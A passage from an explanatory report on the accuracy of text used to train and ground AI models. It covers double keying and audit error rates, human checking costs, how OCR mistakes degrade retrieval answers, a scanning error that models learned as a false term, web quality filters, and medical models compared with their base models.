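Restricting the search to approved sources also does not remove what the model learned in training. If those sources have no answer, the model may give one it learned from an unchecked page, and the reader may not notice. The developer has to choose whether the system should decline in such cases or answer with a clear warning that no approved source supports the answer.

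The mixed view is close to what the publishers already sell in products such as CoCounsel. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much editorial work an approved collection needs. Even the NYU researchers suggest that hospitals develop their own models using institutional data and reserve general models for less sensitive tasks, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

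Some doctors choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical research and education center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Common doses are among the facts a web-trained model is most likely to get right without looking them up, but they are also quick to check against a source, and a mistake could harm a patient.

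## How accurate human checking is and what it costs

The right amount of editorial work for an approved collection depends on how many errors people catch and what they charge. People are far better at copying text than at interpreting it. Two typists working independently can transcribe old books with about one wrong character in 11,000, but postgraduate students who extracted results from medical trials made mistakes on most of the trials.

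### Proofreading and double keying

Suppose a typist makes one mistake in every 2,000 characters, or about one a page. The simplest check is for one proofreader to compare the typed text with the original. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. If the proofreader missed that share of the mistakes, roughly one character in every 6,700 to 12,200 would still be wrong.

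In double keying, software lists every place where the two typists' versions differ, and a third person settles each difference by checking the original. The comparison misses a mistake only if both typists make the same one in the same place. If each typist gets one character in 2,000 wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will mistype a given character once in 4 million. If they type the same wrong character in one in ten of those cases, the remaining error rate is 1 in 40 million, or one wrong character in 20,000 pages.

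Real projects have much higher error rates than the theoretical one. For *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*, Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken (2013) had 22 proofreaders compare 7,208 pages of old German books with images of the originals. They checked 9.9 million characters and found 91 errors per million, or 1 in 11,000. That is better than the 99.95–99.98% accuracy that keying firms usually advertise, but the error rate is still about 3,600 times the theoretical one. The proofreaders probably also missed some errors.

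The theory fails mainly because both typists look at the same page. They most often confused letters that look alike in old German type, such as u and n, or V and B. When a letter is smudged, both may well misread it the same way. If each typist makes one error in 2,000 characters and shares just 18% of those errors with the other, one error in 11,000 characters remains, however careful the third person is. The third person also makes mistakes. Two such typists disagree about once in 1,000 characters, so if the third person settled one difference in a hundred wrongly, that would add an error every 100,000 characters.

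Some of the surviving errors are hard to spot later. Typists turned *geben* (to give) into *gehen* (to go), which a spelling checker would accept, just as it would accept 24 mg for 2.4 mg. Of the 2,758 problems the proofreaders reported, only 830 were transcription errors. Many of the others concerned structure, such as a paragraph split in the wrong place.

Accuracy depends heavily on the condition of the original. Haaf and colleagues found 281 errors per million characters in books from 1780–1799 but 24 in those from 1840–1859. A modern drug label should be even easier to transcribe, and if the regulator publishes it as digital text, nobody needs to retype it.

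### What a 99.995% guarantee covers

The Text Creation Partnership, a library project, transcribed about 55,000 early English books, nearly all printed before 1700. More than one person types each page. In *The results of keying instead of OCR*, the project puts its accuracy at 99.995%, or one error in 20,000 characters. Popham's *When Not to OCR* (2014) reports that editors proofread a random sample of about 5% of each text and send texts that fail back for retyping.

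The guarantee doesn't cover every error. The Text Creation Partnership's *Proofing EEBO materials (unbatched files)* tells editors to count only mistakes that the typist should have avoided and legible text that the typist marked as illegible. Misplaced spaces and misreadings caused by a damaged original don't count. The Partnership's *Calculating error rates for EEBO data* acknowledges that the project also includes spaces in the length of the text, which makes the error rate look about 10% lower.

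EarlyPrint, a project that invites readers to correct these transcriptions, reports corrupt or missing words on a quarter of the pages. This is compatible with the guarantee, which covers only the typists' accuracy, because some of the errors come from damage in the originals.

An audit must be large enough to support the promised error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n characters is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000, an auditor must check about 60,000 characters, or 30 pages, without finding any errors. If the auditor finds one error, the sample must grow to about 95,000 characters with no others.

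A sample from one book may be much smaller. The Partnership's instructions allow one error in a sample of 20,000 characters, and editors usually accept a second. If errors occur at random, a book with twice the permitted error rate will pass about 68% of the time, and one with four times the permitted rate will pass about 24% of the time. Samples from thousands of books can give a good estimate of the project's average error rate, but each sample is too small to give a good estimate for its own book.

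The rule of three also assumes that errors are scattered. In practice they cluster on bad pages, so 30 pages drawn from across a collection are better evidence than 30 in a row.

If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen pages and finds no false statements, and would have recognized any that were there, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all pages in the collection contain one. This holds whether the collection has ten thousand pages or ten billion, so an auditor can measure the error rate of a web-scale corpus quite cheaply. Correcting the corpus costs far more, because somebody has to find each error.

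Newer methods are designed to get more information from each record a person checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests one such method on 50,000 labeled images. The method sorts the labels into 40 groups, partly by whether other annotators agree with them, and updates each group's predicted error rate as the audit proceeds. A legal publisher could group its documents similarly, for example by separating scanned opinions from those courts published as digital text.

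### Copying data from medical records and trials

Clinical researchers have measured human error for decades because a trial's results depend on the data staff enter. Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. These rates are per field, such as one blood pressure reading, so they can't be compared directly with rates per character.

| Method | Fields with errors |
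|---|---|
| A person finds the value in a patient's record | 6.57% |
| Software scans a form | 0.74% |
| One person types from a form | 0.29% |
| Two people type from a form and a third resolves differences | 0.14% |

Single entry got 0.29% of fields wrong, and double entry got about half as many wrong, or about 1 field in 700. If two people each made errors independently at the single-entry rate, both would be wrong on about 1 field in 119,000. Some of the gap between that figure and the measured rate may reflect differences between the studies, since few were controlled comparisons. Garza and colleagues also suspect that researchers with low error rates were more likely to report them.

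The people doing the work may affect accuracy more than the method does. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports initial error rates from 0.02% to 2.12% of values at four sites that used the same double-entry system. After corrections, the project reported a final error rate of zero, but this means only that no confirmed differences between the two entries remained. The comparison cannot detect the same mistake in both entries.

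Software can extract data more accurately than people when records have a regular structure. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, people using double entry made six errors in 1,100 values from lung-function tests, including two wrong dates and two wrong patient numbers, while automatic extraction made none.

Finding a value in a patient's record produced errors about 47 times as often as typing data from a form twice and comparing the two entries. Someone searching a record has to decide which of several readings the study needs, and a second person checking the work may misunderstand the question in the same way.

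The same difficulty affects systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a medical question and are the basis for many clinical recommendations. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (2023) describes a randomized trial in which 100 postgraduate students copied results from published trials. They made errors in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. After double-checking, errors remained in 45% and 40%.

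Professional reviews have errors too. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites an audit that found errors in 20 of 34 reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for its careful methods. Experience may not reduce errors much. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* cites a study in which people working alone made errors about 30% of the time regardless of experience, although the paper's own pilot found that less experienced people made more errors.

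It is less clear how often these errors change a review's conclusions. According to the hip-surgery case study, researchers who had tested this found no statistically significant effect on key outcomes. But *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) examined six studies and found that errors often influenced the estimated effects.

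### When experts judge the content

When two people disagree about whether a page has a "u" or an "n", a third can usually settle it by looking at the page. It is harder to settle whether a contract clause limits liability. Koenecke and colleagues explain that complex legal labeling is difficult even for highly trained readers, because experts may dispute the concept itself or the evidence may be spread through a whole document.

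Experts who discuss their disagreements can catch mistakes that a single expert would miss. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labeled texts separately and then discussed the labels they disagreed on, resolving nearly all of them. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% moved towards finding a contradiction, which suggests that one expert had often overlooked it. But two experts can agree and both be wrong, and Garza and colleagues warn against treating agreement as a measure of accuracy.

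Expert work can contain serious errors. Humanity's Last Exam includes flawed legal questions, and federal agency experts overlooked some unemployment provisions. These examples don't show how often experts typically make errors, but they are reasons not to assume that the rate is close to zero.

An auditor also needs more choices than "right" and "wrong". For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years inspecting all 400,000 documents in a collection used to test document-sorting software. Some labels were wrong, but other documents fitted no category or more than one, and some left the volunteers unsure. A legal editor has the same problem with a case that is still good law on one point and overruled on another.

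### What people charge

Checking digitized text for wrong characters is cheap. The University of Utah Library's *Digital Library Services Pricing* lists scanning with uncorrected OCR at 20 cents to a dollar a page. An old estimate in the Center for History and New Media's *Becoming Digital* put the price of 99.995% accurate text at $1.50 to $2.00 a page, or 75 cents to a dollar per thousand characters if a page has 2,000 characters.

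Difficult originals cost more to transcribe. Trafford, a self-publishing company, charges $5 a page to type up handwriting. *Bedfellows in Mass Digital Conversion* (McCollough, 2009) puts the cost of the Text Creation Partnership's first 25,000 books at about $6.8 million, or $272 each. Typing was the project's greatest expense, but the Partnership still considered it cheaper than correcting poor OCR. Machine transcription can also be expensive. In *Project management*, BlueGreen Labs estimated €60,000 for machine transcription of about 75,000 pages of old climate tables, but expected the true cost to be at least double because the software would need several attempts.

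Expert legal judgment can cost around a hundred times as much per page as keying. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of 510 commercial contracts in which law students marked 41 types of clause. Each student had 70 to 100 hours of training and followed more than 100 pages of rules, and three other people checked each annotation.

Hendrycks and colleagues value this work at over $2 million, assuming at least four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, 5 to 10 minutes per review and a rate of $500 an hour. Four reviews per page would take 3,100 to 6,200 hours and cost $1.5 million to $3.1 million, or $167 to $333 a page. But $500 an hour is what a large law firm charges its clients, and students did much of the work. At $50 an hour, the same hours would cost $155,000 to $310,000.

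CUAD also needed labeling only once, because a signed contract doesn't change unless the parties amend it. Publishers of statutes or drug labels, however, have to recheck their collections whenever a legislature or regulator acts, so they keep permanent editorial staffs.

It is impractical for people to read a web-scale training corpus even once. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has about 11 trillion words, at 0.75 words a token. At 250 words a minute, reading it once would take 750 million hours, or 375,000 working years of 2,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $15 billion for the reading alone, without looking anything up. One person could read the Australian criminal law book that Butler and Butler used in about 125 hours, or three working weeks.

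Large collections for a single field are closer in size to the web than to that book. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese legal models on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal. At the same rates, reading them all once would take about 2,500 working years, though the ratio of words to tokens differs in Chinese. The developers extracted text from PDFs with OCR, cleaned it automatically and had people verify only key fields. They also kept legal documents only from the past five years and favored statutes still in force, which reduces the number of outdated rules with little effort.

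### What AI-assisted checking changes

AI has made a first reading affordable. If a model costs 10 cents per million tokens, it can read all 15 trillion tokens for $1.5 million, a ten-thousandth of what human readers would cost in the example above. The total saving depends on how many errors the model misses and how many correct statements it flags by mistake.

Suppose a collection has a million statements about drugs and 1% are wrong. A model that catches 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct statements will flag 9,500 wrong statements and 19,800 correct ones. At five minutes each, experts can review these 29,300 statements in about 2,400 hours, compared with 83,000 hours for the whole collection. They will spend about two-thirds of their review time on correct statements. If the experts make no mistakes, only the 500 errors the model missed will remain.

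Catching more errors usually means accepting more false alarms. When Hendrycks and colleagues set their best model to find 80% of the relevant contract clauses, 44% of the passages it highlighted were relevant. When they set it to find 90%, only 17.8% were relevant, so a lawyer would read four to five irrelevant passages for each relevant one. Current models are much better than that 2021 model, but their users still have to choose a threshold. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) therefore examines both how many relevant passages a contract-review model finds and how much text it leaves for a person to check.

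AI checkers are also likely to leave different errors from those typists leave. A model whose training ended before March 2026 might flag the correct 7.2 mg dose of Wegovy as a mistake. It might also "correct" a misprint in a statute, although a lawyer needs to see the text as the legislature published it. Typists correct misprints too. Haaf and colleagues found a book in which a typist had silently changed *drs* to *des*.

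A second model checking the first may make the same mistakes, because models trained on many of the same web pages may share misconceptions. A person who sees a model's answer first may also be inclined to accept it. The experts in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* worked without seeing the model's prediction or the original label, which is a sensible precaution for anyone auditing documents with AI.

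Machine-written training text is particularly hard to check. The LegalOne developers had a large model paraphrase legal texts, then used software to remove paraphrases whose meaning was too far from the original. This filter should catch a passage that goes off topic, but it could easily miss one that changes "may" to "must", since the two versions would be nearly identical.

Automatic quality scores are not yet a good substitute for experts in law or finance. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores could predict which datasets would improve a model. The best score predicted this fairly well in medicine, but every score predicted poorly in law and finance. They also had AI systems turn textbooks into training questions and answers. Adding this material to a general training set often made models worse, although one method raised a small model's finance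 score by nearly 20 points. The study's scores measure how useful data is for training, not whether it is true.

In a small retrieval corpus, people can check every detail that could cause serious harm if wrong. If a reference book contains 5,000 doses, dates and filing deadlines, software can list them beside images of the original pages. At 30 seconds each, one person could compare them all with the originals in about 42 hours. Checking whether each one is still current would take longer.

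## Whether errors in the text reach the answer

Spending 42 hours comparing doses and deadlines with the original pages makes sense only if wrong characters lead to wrong answers. They often don't, because a language model can interpret most misspelled words correctly. But it can rarely correct a wrong digit, and it also does badly when software has scrambled a table or run two columns together, even if every character is right.

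### How software misreads a page

Software that turns a page image into text has to recognize the characters, put the blocks of text in order and rebuild any tables. The most familiar mistakes are character errors, such as an 8 for a 3 or a missing decimal point. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), which tested how well models extract details from forms and receipts, describes garbled dates and amounts. A model could often still identify the field, but the exact value was lost.

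Other errors come from misreading the layout of tables and columns. In an example from *OCR or Not?* (2026), a system gave an item's quantity as 12 instead of 3 because it took the number from a neighboring row. Software that reads straight across a two-column page joins half a sentence from each column. Software can also omit text. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a model that left out the label "Social" and its 25% weight from a set of environmental, social and governance scores but kept the other labels and all three scores.

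Many newer OCR systems are language models that transcribe text from page images. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models used this way sometimes add words that are not on the page or change a detail to suit the context. Proofreaders are less likely to notice these errors than garbled letters because the text still reads fluently.

OCR is still far from perfect. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tested 58 models, some released as late as September 2026, on 1,475 artificial pages, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Each page came in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a photograph or screenshot. The best model averaged 79.69 out of 100. This score combines results for text, tables and formulas, so it does not mean that one character in five was wrong. On average, models scored 11.6 points lower on the photographs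 and screenshots than on the clean pages.

### Why a wrong digit is harder to repair than a misspelled word

A wrong digit is harder to catch than a wrong letter because the result is still a number. A wrong letter usually produces something that isn't a word, and the rest of the sentence shows what it should be. For example, section 1983 of title 42 of the US Code lets people sue officials who violate their rights, while section 1988 deals with matters such as lawyers' fees. If software reads the 3 as an 8, the citation points to a real but different law.

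*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a nineteenth-century text about vaccination. The question was about cases of erysipelas, a skin infection, at a hospital. One OCR system misread "consequence" as "conserquence", and the model still answered correctly that 57 infants had died. Another system misread "erysipelas" as "crysipelas", and the model listed illnesses that included chronic eczema. The misspelling may not have caused the bad answer, but misreading a key term from the question is more likely to matter than misreading an ordinary word.

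*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) found that in English and French, substituted characters lowered answer quality faster than extra or missing ones. A substitution can turn one valid word into another, leaving the model no sign of an error.

A short calculation shows how much accuracy a number needs. The dose "2.4 mg" has six characters, counting the space. If software reads each character correctly with probability a, and errors are independent, the whole dose is intact with probability a⁶:

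0.99⁶ ≈ 94.1%

0.99995⁶ ≈ 99.97%

A collection of 5,000 such doses would contain about 293 damaged ones at 99% character accuracy and one or two at 99.995%. If the chance that a passage is correct fell from 99.9% to 94.1%, the verified collection's accuracy would fall from 89% to 85% under the formula from the first section.

The calculation somewhat overstates the danger, since a model would probably understand "2.4 rng" as "2.4 mg". If only the two digits and the decimal point matter, 97% of doses are intact at 99% character accuracy. Errors also cluster on bad pages, so the share of intact doses will be higher in a sharp scan and lower in a smudged one.

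Software can check some numbers against other text in the same document. Contracts often give a sum in both figures and words, so software can compare the two. It can also check whether a column of figures adds up to its total. But a dose in a table usually has no second version to compare it with.

### Accurate text with wrong facts

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate, the share of characters that differ from the original. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) criticizes this measure for treating all substitutions alike, although a wrong digit in a bank balance does more harm than a wrong letter in a description.

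He and colleagues tested the difference directly. Four annotators marked 9,481 facts on 859 pages of financial and legal documents, and 13 systems then transcribed the pages. GPT-4o, using fixed rules as well, judged whether the transcriptions preserved each fact. If a system transcribed "(1,200)", which is accounting notation for a negative number, as "1,200", the fact counted as wrong.

The best system preserved 97.23% of the facts and the worst preserved 65.68%. Word overlap, the share of matching words, was a poor guide to factual accuracy. Two systems that differed by 0.12 points in overlap differed by 7.22 points in accuracy. MinerU2.5, a specialized OCR program, got 98.76% of numbers right but only 54.05% of currency symbols and units such as "thousand" and "million". Unit errors could make the amounts on a balance sheet wrong by a factor of a thousand even if every digit is right.

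Software doesn't always misread numbers more often than names or dates. In tests by He and colleagues, numbers were the most accurate of the five types of fact for MinerU2.5 and another OCR program, PP-OCRv5. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that numbers and monetary units are consistently the most vulnerable facts. The main reason to check numbers is that errors in them are hard to repair afterwards.

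### How much OCR lowers answer accuracy

Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of whether OCR errors affect answers. They collected 1,261 PDFs from seven fields, including law and finance, and had experts correct a transcription of every page. GPT-4o wrote questions from the corrected text, and 8,498 remained after filtering. The researchers compared the corrected text with the output of six OCR systems, using the same questions, search methods and answering models throughout.

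In the revised version of the paper, answers scored 36.1 out of 100 with the corrected text and 31.1 with the best OCR system, a drop of about 14%. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. The best OCR result was 48.1 in law, compared with 49.6 for corrected text, and 22.9 in finance, compared with 27.2. The gap was probably smaller in law because the legal documents included many dense contracts, which are mostly prose, while the financial ones had large tables and charts.

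These results are now mainly of historical interest. The answering models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their low scores on perfect text show that most of their mistakes had nothing to do with OCR. But even a better answering model, trained to handle noisy passages, scored higher on corrected text (46.8) than on text from Azure, a commercial OCR service (42.8).

Zhang and colleagues also added folds, shadows and blur to the page images. The worst damage cut the performance of most search methods and answering models by nearly half. Stray formatting, such as unnecessary bold markers, had little effect on performance on questions about plain text.

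Sun, Wangdexian and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger answering model, GPT-5, in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*. They selected 570 of 10,000 business documents. The selection covered eleven difficult types, such as historical books and tables that run across pages, and included some normal documents. They processed these with ten OCR systems, keeping the search method and answering model the same. Another model graded the answers.

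The paper reports 100% answer accuracy with perfect text for every type of document, but a later experiment in the same paper gives averages of 89.76% for perfect text and 73.54% for OCR text. The difference of 16.22 points matches the average gap given elsewhere in the paper. The 100% most likely comes from rescaling the scores so that perfect text equals 100. GPT-5 evidently missed about one question in ten even with perfect text, so the presence of the answers in the documents doesn't by itself explain the 100%.

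A 16-point loss is large, but Sun and colleagues chose difficult documents, so an ordinary collection should lose less. Accuracy also depended heavily on the OCR system. On the paper's apparently rescaled figures, accuracy for historical books ranged from 8.63% with GPT-4o's transcription to 83.45% with HunyuanOCR's. These books had vertical text and traditional Chinese characters, so the range is weak evidence about English court records. For tables that ran across pages, accuracy ranged from 25.74% to 74.59%.

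Scattered damage did much less harm than lost structure. On pages with watermarks, the OCR systems averaged 80.5% on transcription, but answer accuracy was 90.2%. On pages with complicated columns, text from PaddleOCR-VL, one of the stronger systems, lowered answer accuracy by 32 points. The jumbled text also made pages harder to find, reducing the share of the needed evidence that the search found by 20 points.

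The most striking mismatch between OCR accuracy and answer accuracy came from documents that use underlining, color or other styling to convey meaning. OCR accuracy averaged 82.9%, but answer accuracy was only about 53% (52.8% in the paper's text and 53.0% in a figure caption). In one contract, someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" and replaced it with "sixty (60)". The OCR output was "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", which had every character correct but did not show the deletion. The model failed to identify which deadline applied and cited "drafting errors".

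The 53% figure needs some caution, because Sun and colleagues wrote the questions for these documents by hand to ask about things like underlined or red text. A system that loses the underlining will fail such questions. Losing the strikethrough on crossed-out text in a contract is a serious problem, but most legal questions don't depend on styling.

### Searching page images instead of text

A system can avoid some of these errors by searching images of the pages directly. A model turns parts of each image into lists of numbers and compares them with the question, as an ordinary retrieval system does with passages of text.

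*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compared searching OCR text with searching page images on 4,196 US Department of Energy documents, ranging from digital originals to almost illegible scans. The right document was among the top five results for 63.6% of questions with text from a strong OCR model, and for 35.5% with page images. Page images did better on a different set of documents, by 66.7% to 40.6%, but the image model had already been trained on that kind of data.

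The comparison was uneven because the OCR model had 90 billion parameters and the image model had 7 billion. With a weaker OCR program, text search scored only 37.7% on the Energy Department documents, about the same as image search. The study therefore compared two realistic products more than the two methods themselves.

Poor scans did little damage to text search. The strong OCR pipeline found the right document for 65% of questions about good scans and 59% about the worst. Most and colleagues also saw no clear decline in answer quality as the scans got worse, but they measured quality by word overlap, and those scores were low throughout and might not reflect a wrong number.

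Page images help most where layout matters. Zhang and colleagues compared image search with the best OCR text and found almost the same overall scores, 40.2 and 40.6. Images did better on charts and slightly better on tables, while OCR text did better on prose. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 answer from page images, average accuracy fell from 73.54% to 52.92%, but it rose for documents with meaningful styling. A sensible compromise is to search the text and also give the model the page image when the answer is in a table or marked-up contract.

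### A bad scan that may have taught models a false term

An extraction error in a training corpus can outlast the document that contained it. In November 2022, a Russian chemist commented online about an odd phrase in a published paper, "vegetative electron microscopy". No such technique exists. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that the phrase might come from a two-column article published in 1959. In that article, "vegetative" is level with "electron microscopy" in the next column, so software that ignored the column break would have joined them.

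Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found a second likely cause, a mistranslation from Farsi. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Two papers by Iranian scientists, from 2017 and 2019, used "vegetative" instead of "scanning" in English captions and abstracts.

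The researchers tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues compared what was known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source, but they couldn't confirm this because developers don't publish the exact contents of their training sets.

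The test shows that models had learned the phrase, but not how often they would use it in an ordinary answer. It also can't separate the effect of the scan from that of the translation error. If the published papers were the main source, fixing the scan would not have kept models from learning the phrase.

A character check would have missed the error in the scan, because every word was correct. Approving only scientific journals would not have helped either, because the phrase had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. Elsevier at first defended one of them, telling Retraction Watch that the term was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

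Removing the phrase from future training data is hard because a filter that deletes every page containing it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

### Where checking characters is worth the money

The best candidates for human checking are numbers in scanned documents, especially doses, statute sections, dates and the contents of tables. Double keying is worth the money for a table of doses from an old reference book, but not for hundreds of pages of commentary. Checkers also need to confirm that each number in a table is in the right row and has the right unit. In contracts, they must also check crossed-out text.

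A cheaper method is to run two different OCR systems and have a person check only the numbers on which the systems disagree. Like double keying, this would miss shared mistakes.

Using a language model to clean up the text is riskier. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found that every pipeline with this step scored worse overall than the same pipeline without it. Some of the changes counted as errors were harmless to a modern reader, such as updated spellings of old words. But a model given only the text cannot reliably correct a misread dose.

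Checking every character of ordinary prose probably adds little to the accuracy of answers, as long as the scan is readable and the text is in the right order. An archive that wants faithful copies for historians has other reasons to pay for this checking.

Character checking is unnecessary when a publisher supplies the text in digital form, as most regulators, legislatures and courts now do for new documents. Using that text directly is better than running OCR on an image of it, which can only introduce errors. A web page or structured file is usually safer than a PDF, which may contain the right characters without recording which cells form a row or which column comes first. A hospital that downloads current drug labels as digital text needs only a few checks of the tables, and can spend the rest of its budget on making sure that each label is still in force.

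## Training on selected domain text compared with training on the web

Few developers pay people to proofread training text. They select it instead, mostly with software, and call the result "curated". Models trained on selected text usually do better than others of the same size, often by a few points on a test. In medicine, however, the best general-purpose models still outscore them, and the main experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the text's accuracy.

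### Three meanings of "curated"

A curated corpus may simply be text from one field, such as PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, which includes studies that later turned out to be wrong. It may instead contain pages on every subject that scored highly on a quality filter. Or people may have checked the documents, either against the originals or for authority, as UpToDate's editors do.

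Many training sets mix these approaches. The corpus for the LegalOne models, for example, is mostly Chinese legal text, some of which passed a quality filter and a little of which was checked by people. If a model improves after training on such a mixture, we can't tell from its score alone which kind of selection helped.

### How a quality filter works

FineWeb-Edu, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, shows the usual method of selecting training text from the web. A large language model scored several hundred thousand sample web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Using it on every page would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small classifier to predict its scores. They then ran the classifier on all the pages and dropped those that scored below 3, which left about 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens.

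Nobody checks a page against a reliable source at any stage. The large model may detect an obvious falsehood, but the small classifier learns only what high-scoring pages tend to look like.

Filters also discard useful pages. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's Alice AI team measured this while building a Russian-language model. The team searched the web for pages that would help answer its factual test questions, confirmed that training on them raised scores, and checked how many were in its own data. Only 35% had reached the final corpus. Another 41% had never entered the raw collection, and filters had removed the remaining 24%, which is about four in ten of the useful pages that had been collected.

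Part of the problem was the size of the classifier. The team had a large model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two classifiers performed about equally well overall but ranked documents differently. Adding the documents that the larger classifier scored highest brought the most consistent gains, so the smaller one had been rejecting good material.

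Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours. The team therefore used lightweight filters to remove clearly irrelevant pages and ran the larger classifier on only about 5% of the corpus. This kept roughly 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computation.

A filter can also be too loose. When the team added several trillion tokens of broadly selected science and engineering pages, engineering scores rose but other scores fell. A narrower selection of several hundred billion tokens worked better. For a medical or legal model, the strictness of the filter may therefore matter as much as the field the text comes from.

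### Early specialized models

When models were small, the case for training them on text from one field seemed strong. In 2020, Gu, Tinn and colleagues at Microsoft trained PubMedBERT from scratch on PubMed abstracts (*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*). It did better on biomedical language tasks than similar models that had started with general text. Many of those tasks involved recognizing items in a passage, such as drug and disease names, and few resembled the questions doctors now ask chatbots.

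Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried the approach on a much larger scale. BloombergGPT (2023) had 50 billion parameters and was trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* reported that GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on most of the tasks they had in common. The specialized corpus did not make up for a weaker model, though the financial text may still have helped, since the two models differed in almost every respect.

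Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues reached a different result in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023). They compared 12 models, ranging from 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three tasks that involved reading patient records. Small models trained on hospital notes beat much larger general models that had seen only a few examples in the prompt. The small models were also trained on the tasks themselves, which gave them a second advantage. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and rarely appear on the web, so one would expect specialized text to help most with them.

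### Medical models compared with their base models

The fairest test of medical training compares a medical model with the general model its developers started from. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six medical models. It covers 61 models in all, tested on 19 sets of tasks with verifiable answers, such as exam questions and dose calculations. A smaller group of models also took open-ended tests graded by other AI models.

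The table gives results for the verifiable tasks. A win rate is roughly how often a model beats the others, averaged over the tests.

| Medical model | Base model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.321 | 0.376 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.603 | 0.598 |

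Five of the six medical models beat their base models, but two of those five results are doubtful. A table elsewhere in the paper lists AntAngelMed at 0.489 and its base model at 0.487, which would be almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 reasons step by step before answering and its base model does not, so its advantage may have little to do with medical training. The clearest results are for the three MedGemma models, Google's medical versions of Gemma.

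Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its base model on verifiable tasks but clearly better on open-ended ones, with a win rate of 0.568 against 0.516. Medical training may therefore improve a model's explanations and advice more than its exam scores.

Even a clean comparison with a base model doesn't isolate the effect of the text. According to Ren and colleagues, the developers of MedGemma and Baichuan-M2 also trained the models on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. A better source of medical text may therefore account for only part of the gains in the table.

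Grading can also understate a medical model's accuracy. Warner and colleagues noticed that small and medically trained models more often gave answers in the wrong format, so a strict grading program marked correct answers wrong. They wrote a more lenient program. Earlier comparisons without one may have underrated medical models.

### Exam questions and hospital records

Ren and colleagues compared 13 medical models with their base models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On eight sets of mostly exam-style questions, 12 of the 13 improved. BioMed-R1-8B averaged 61.3%, compared with 51.5% for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, seems to have had faulty parameters.

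Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no special medical training, beat them all with an average of 66.0%, and even the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 62.5%. Choosing a newer base model therefore raised scores more than medical training did, which added about ten points to an older model.

The researchers then made a harder test from 1,000 hospital admissions. Models had to work out which drug was missing from a patient's prescriptions, or which procedures the patient needed. MedGemma 4B had beaten its base model by 7.6 points on the exam-style questions, but it scored 10.2 points lower than the base model on the hospital test (26.9% against 37.1%). m1-7B-23K also beat its base model on the exam-style questions but did slightly worse on the hospital test. Ren and colleagues suggest that medical training sets, which come largely from exams or other AI models, don't reflect the complexity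 of real records.

The gain from medical training also depended on the base model. The HuatuoGPT-o1 method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 28.5% to 37.3% on the hospital test, but it raised Qwen 2.5 7B only from 40.4% to 41.0%. Qwen's earlier training may already have covered much of the same medical material, or the method may have suited Llama better. GPT-5 scored 64.1%, far above every small model, with or without medical training.

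### Why general-purpose models still lead

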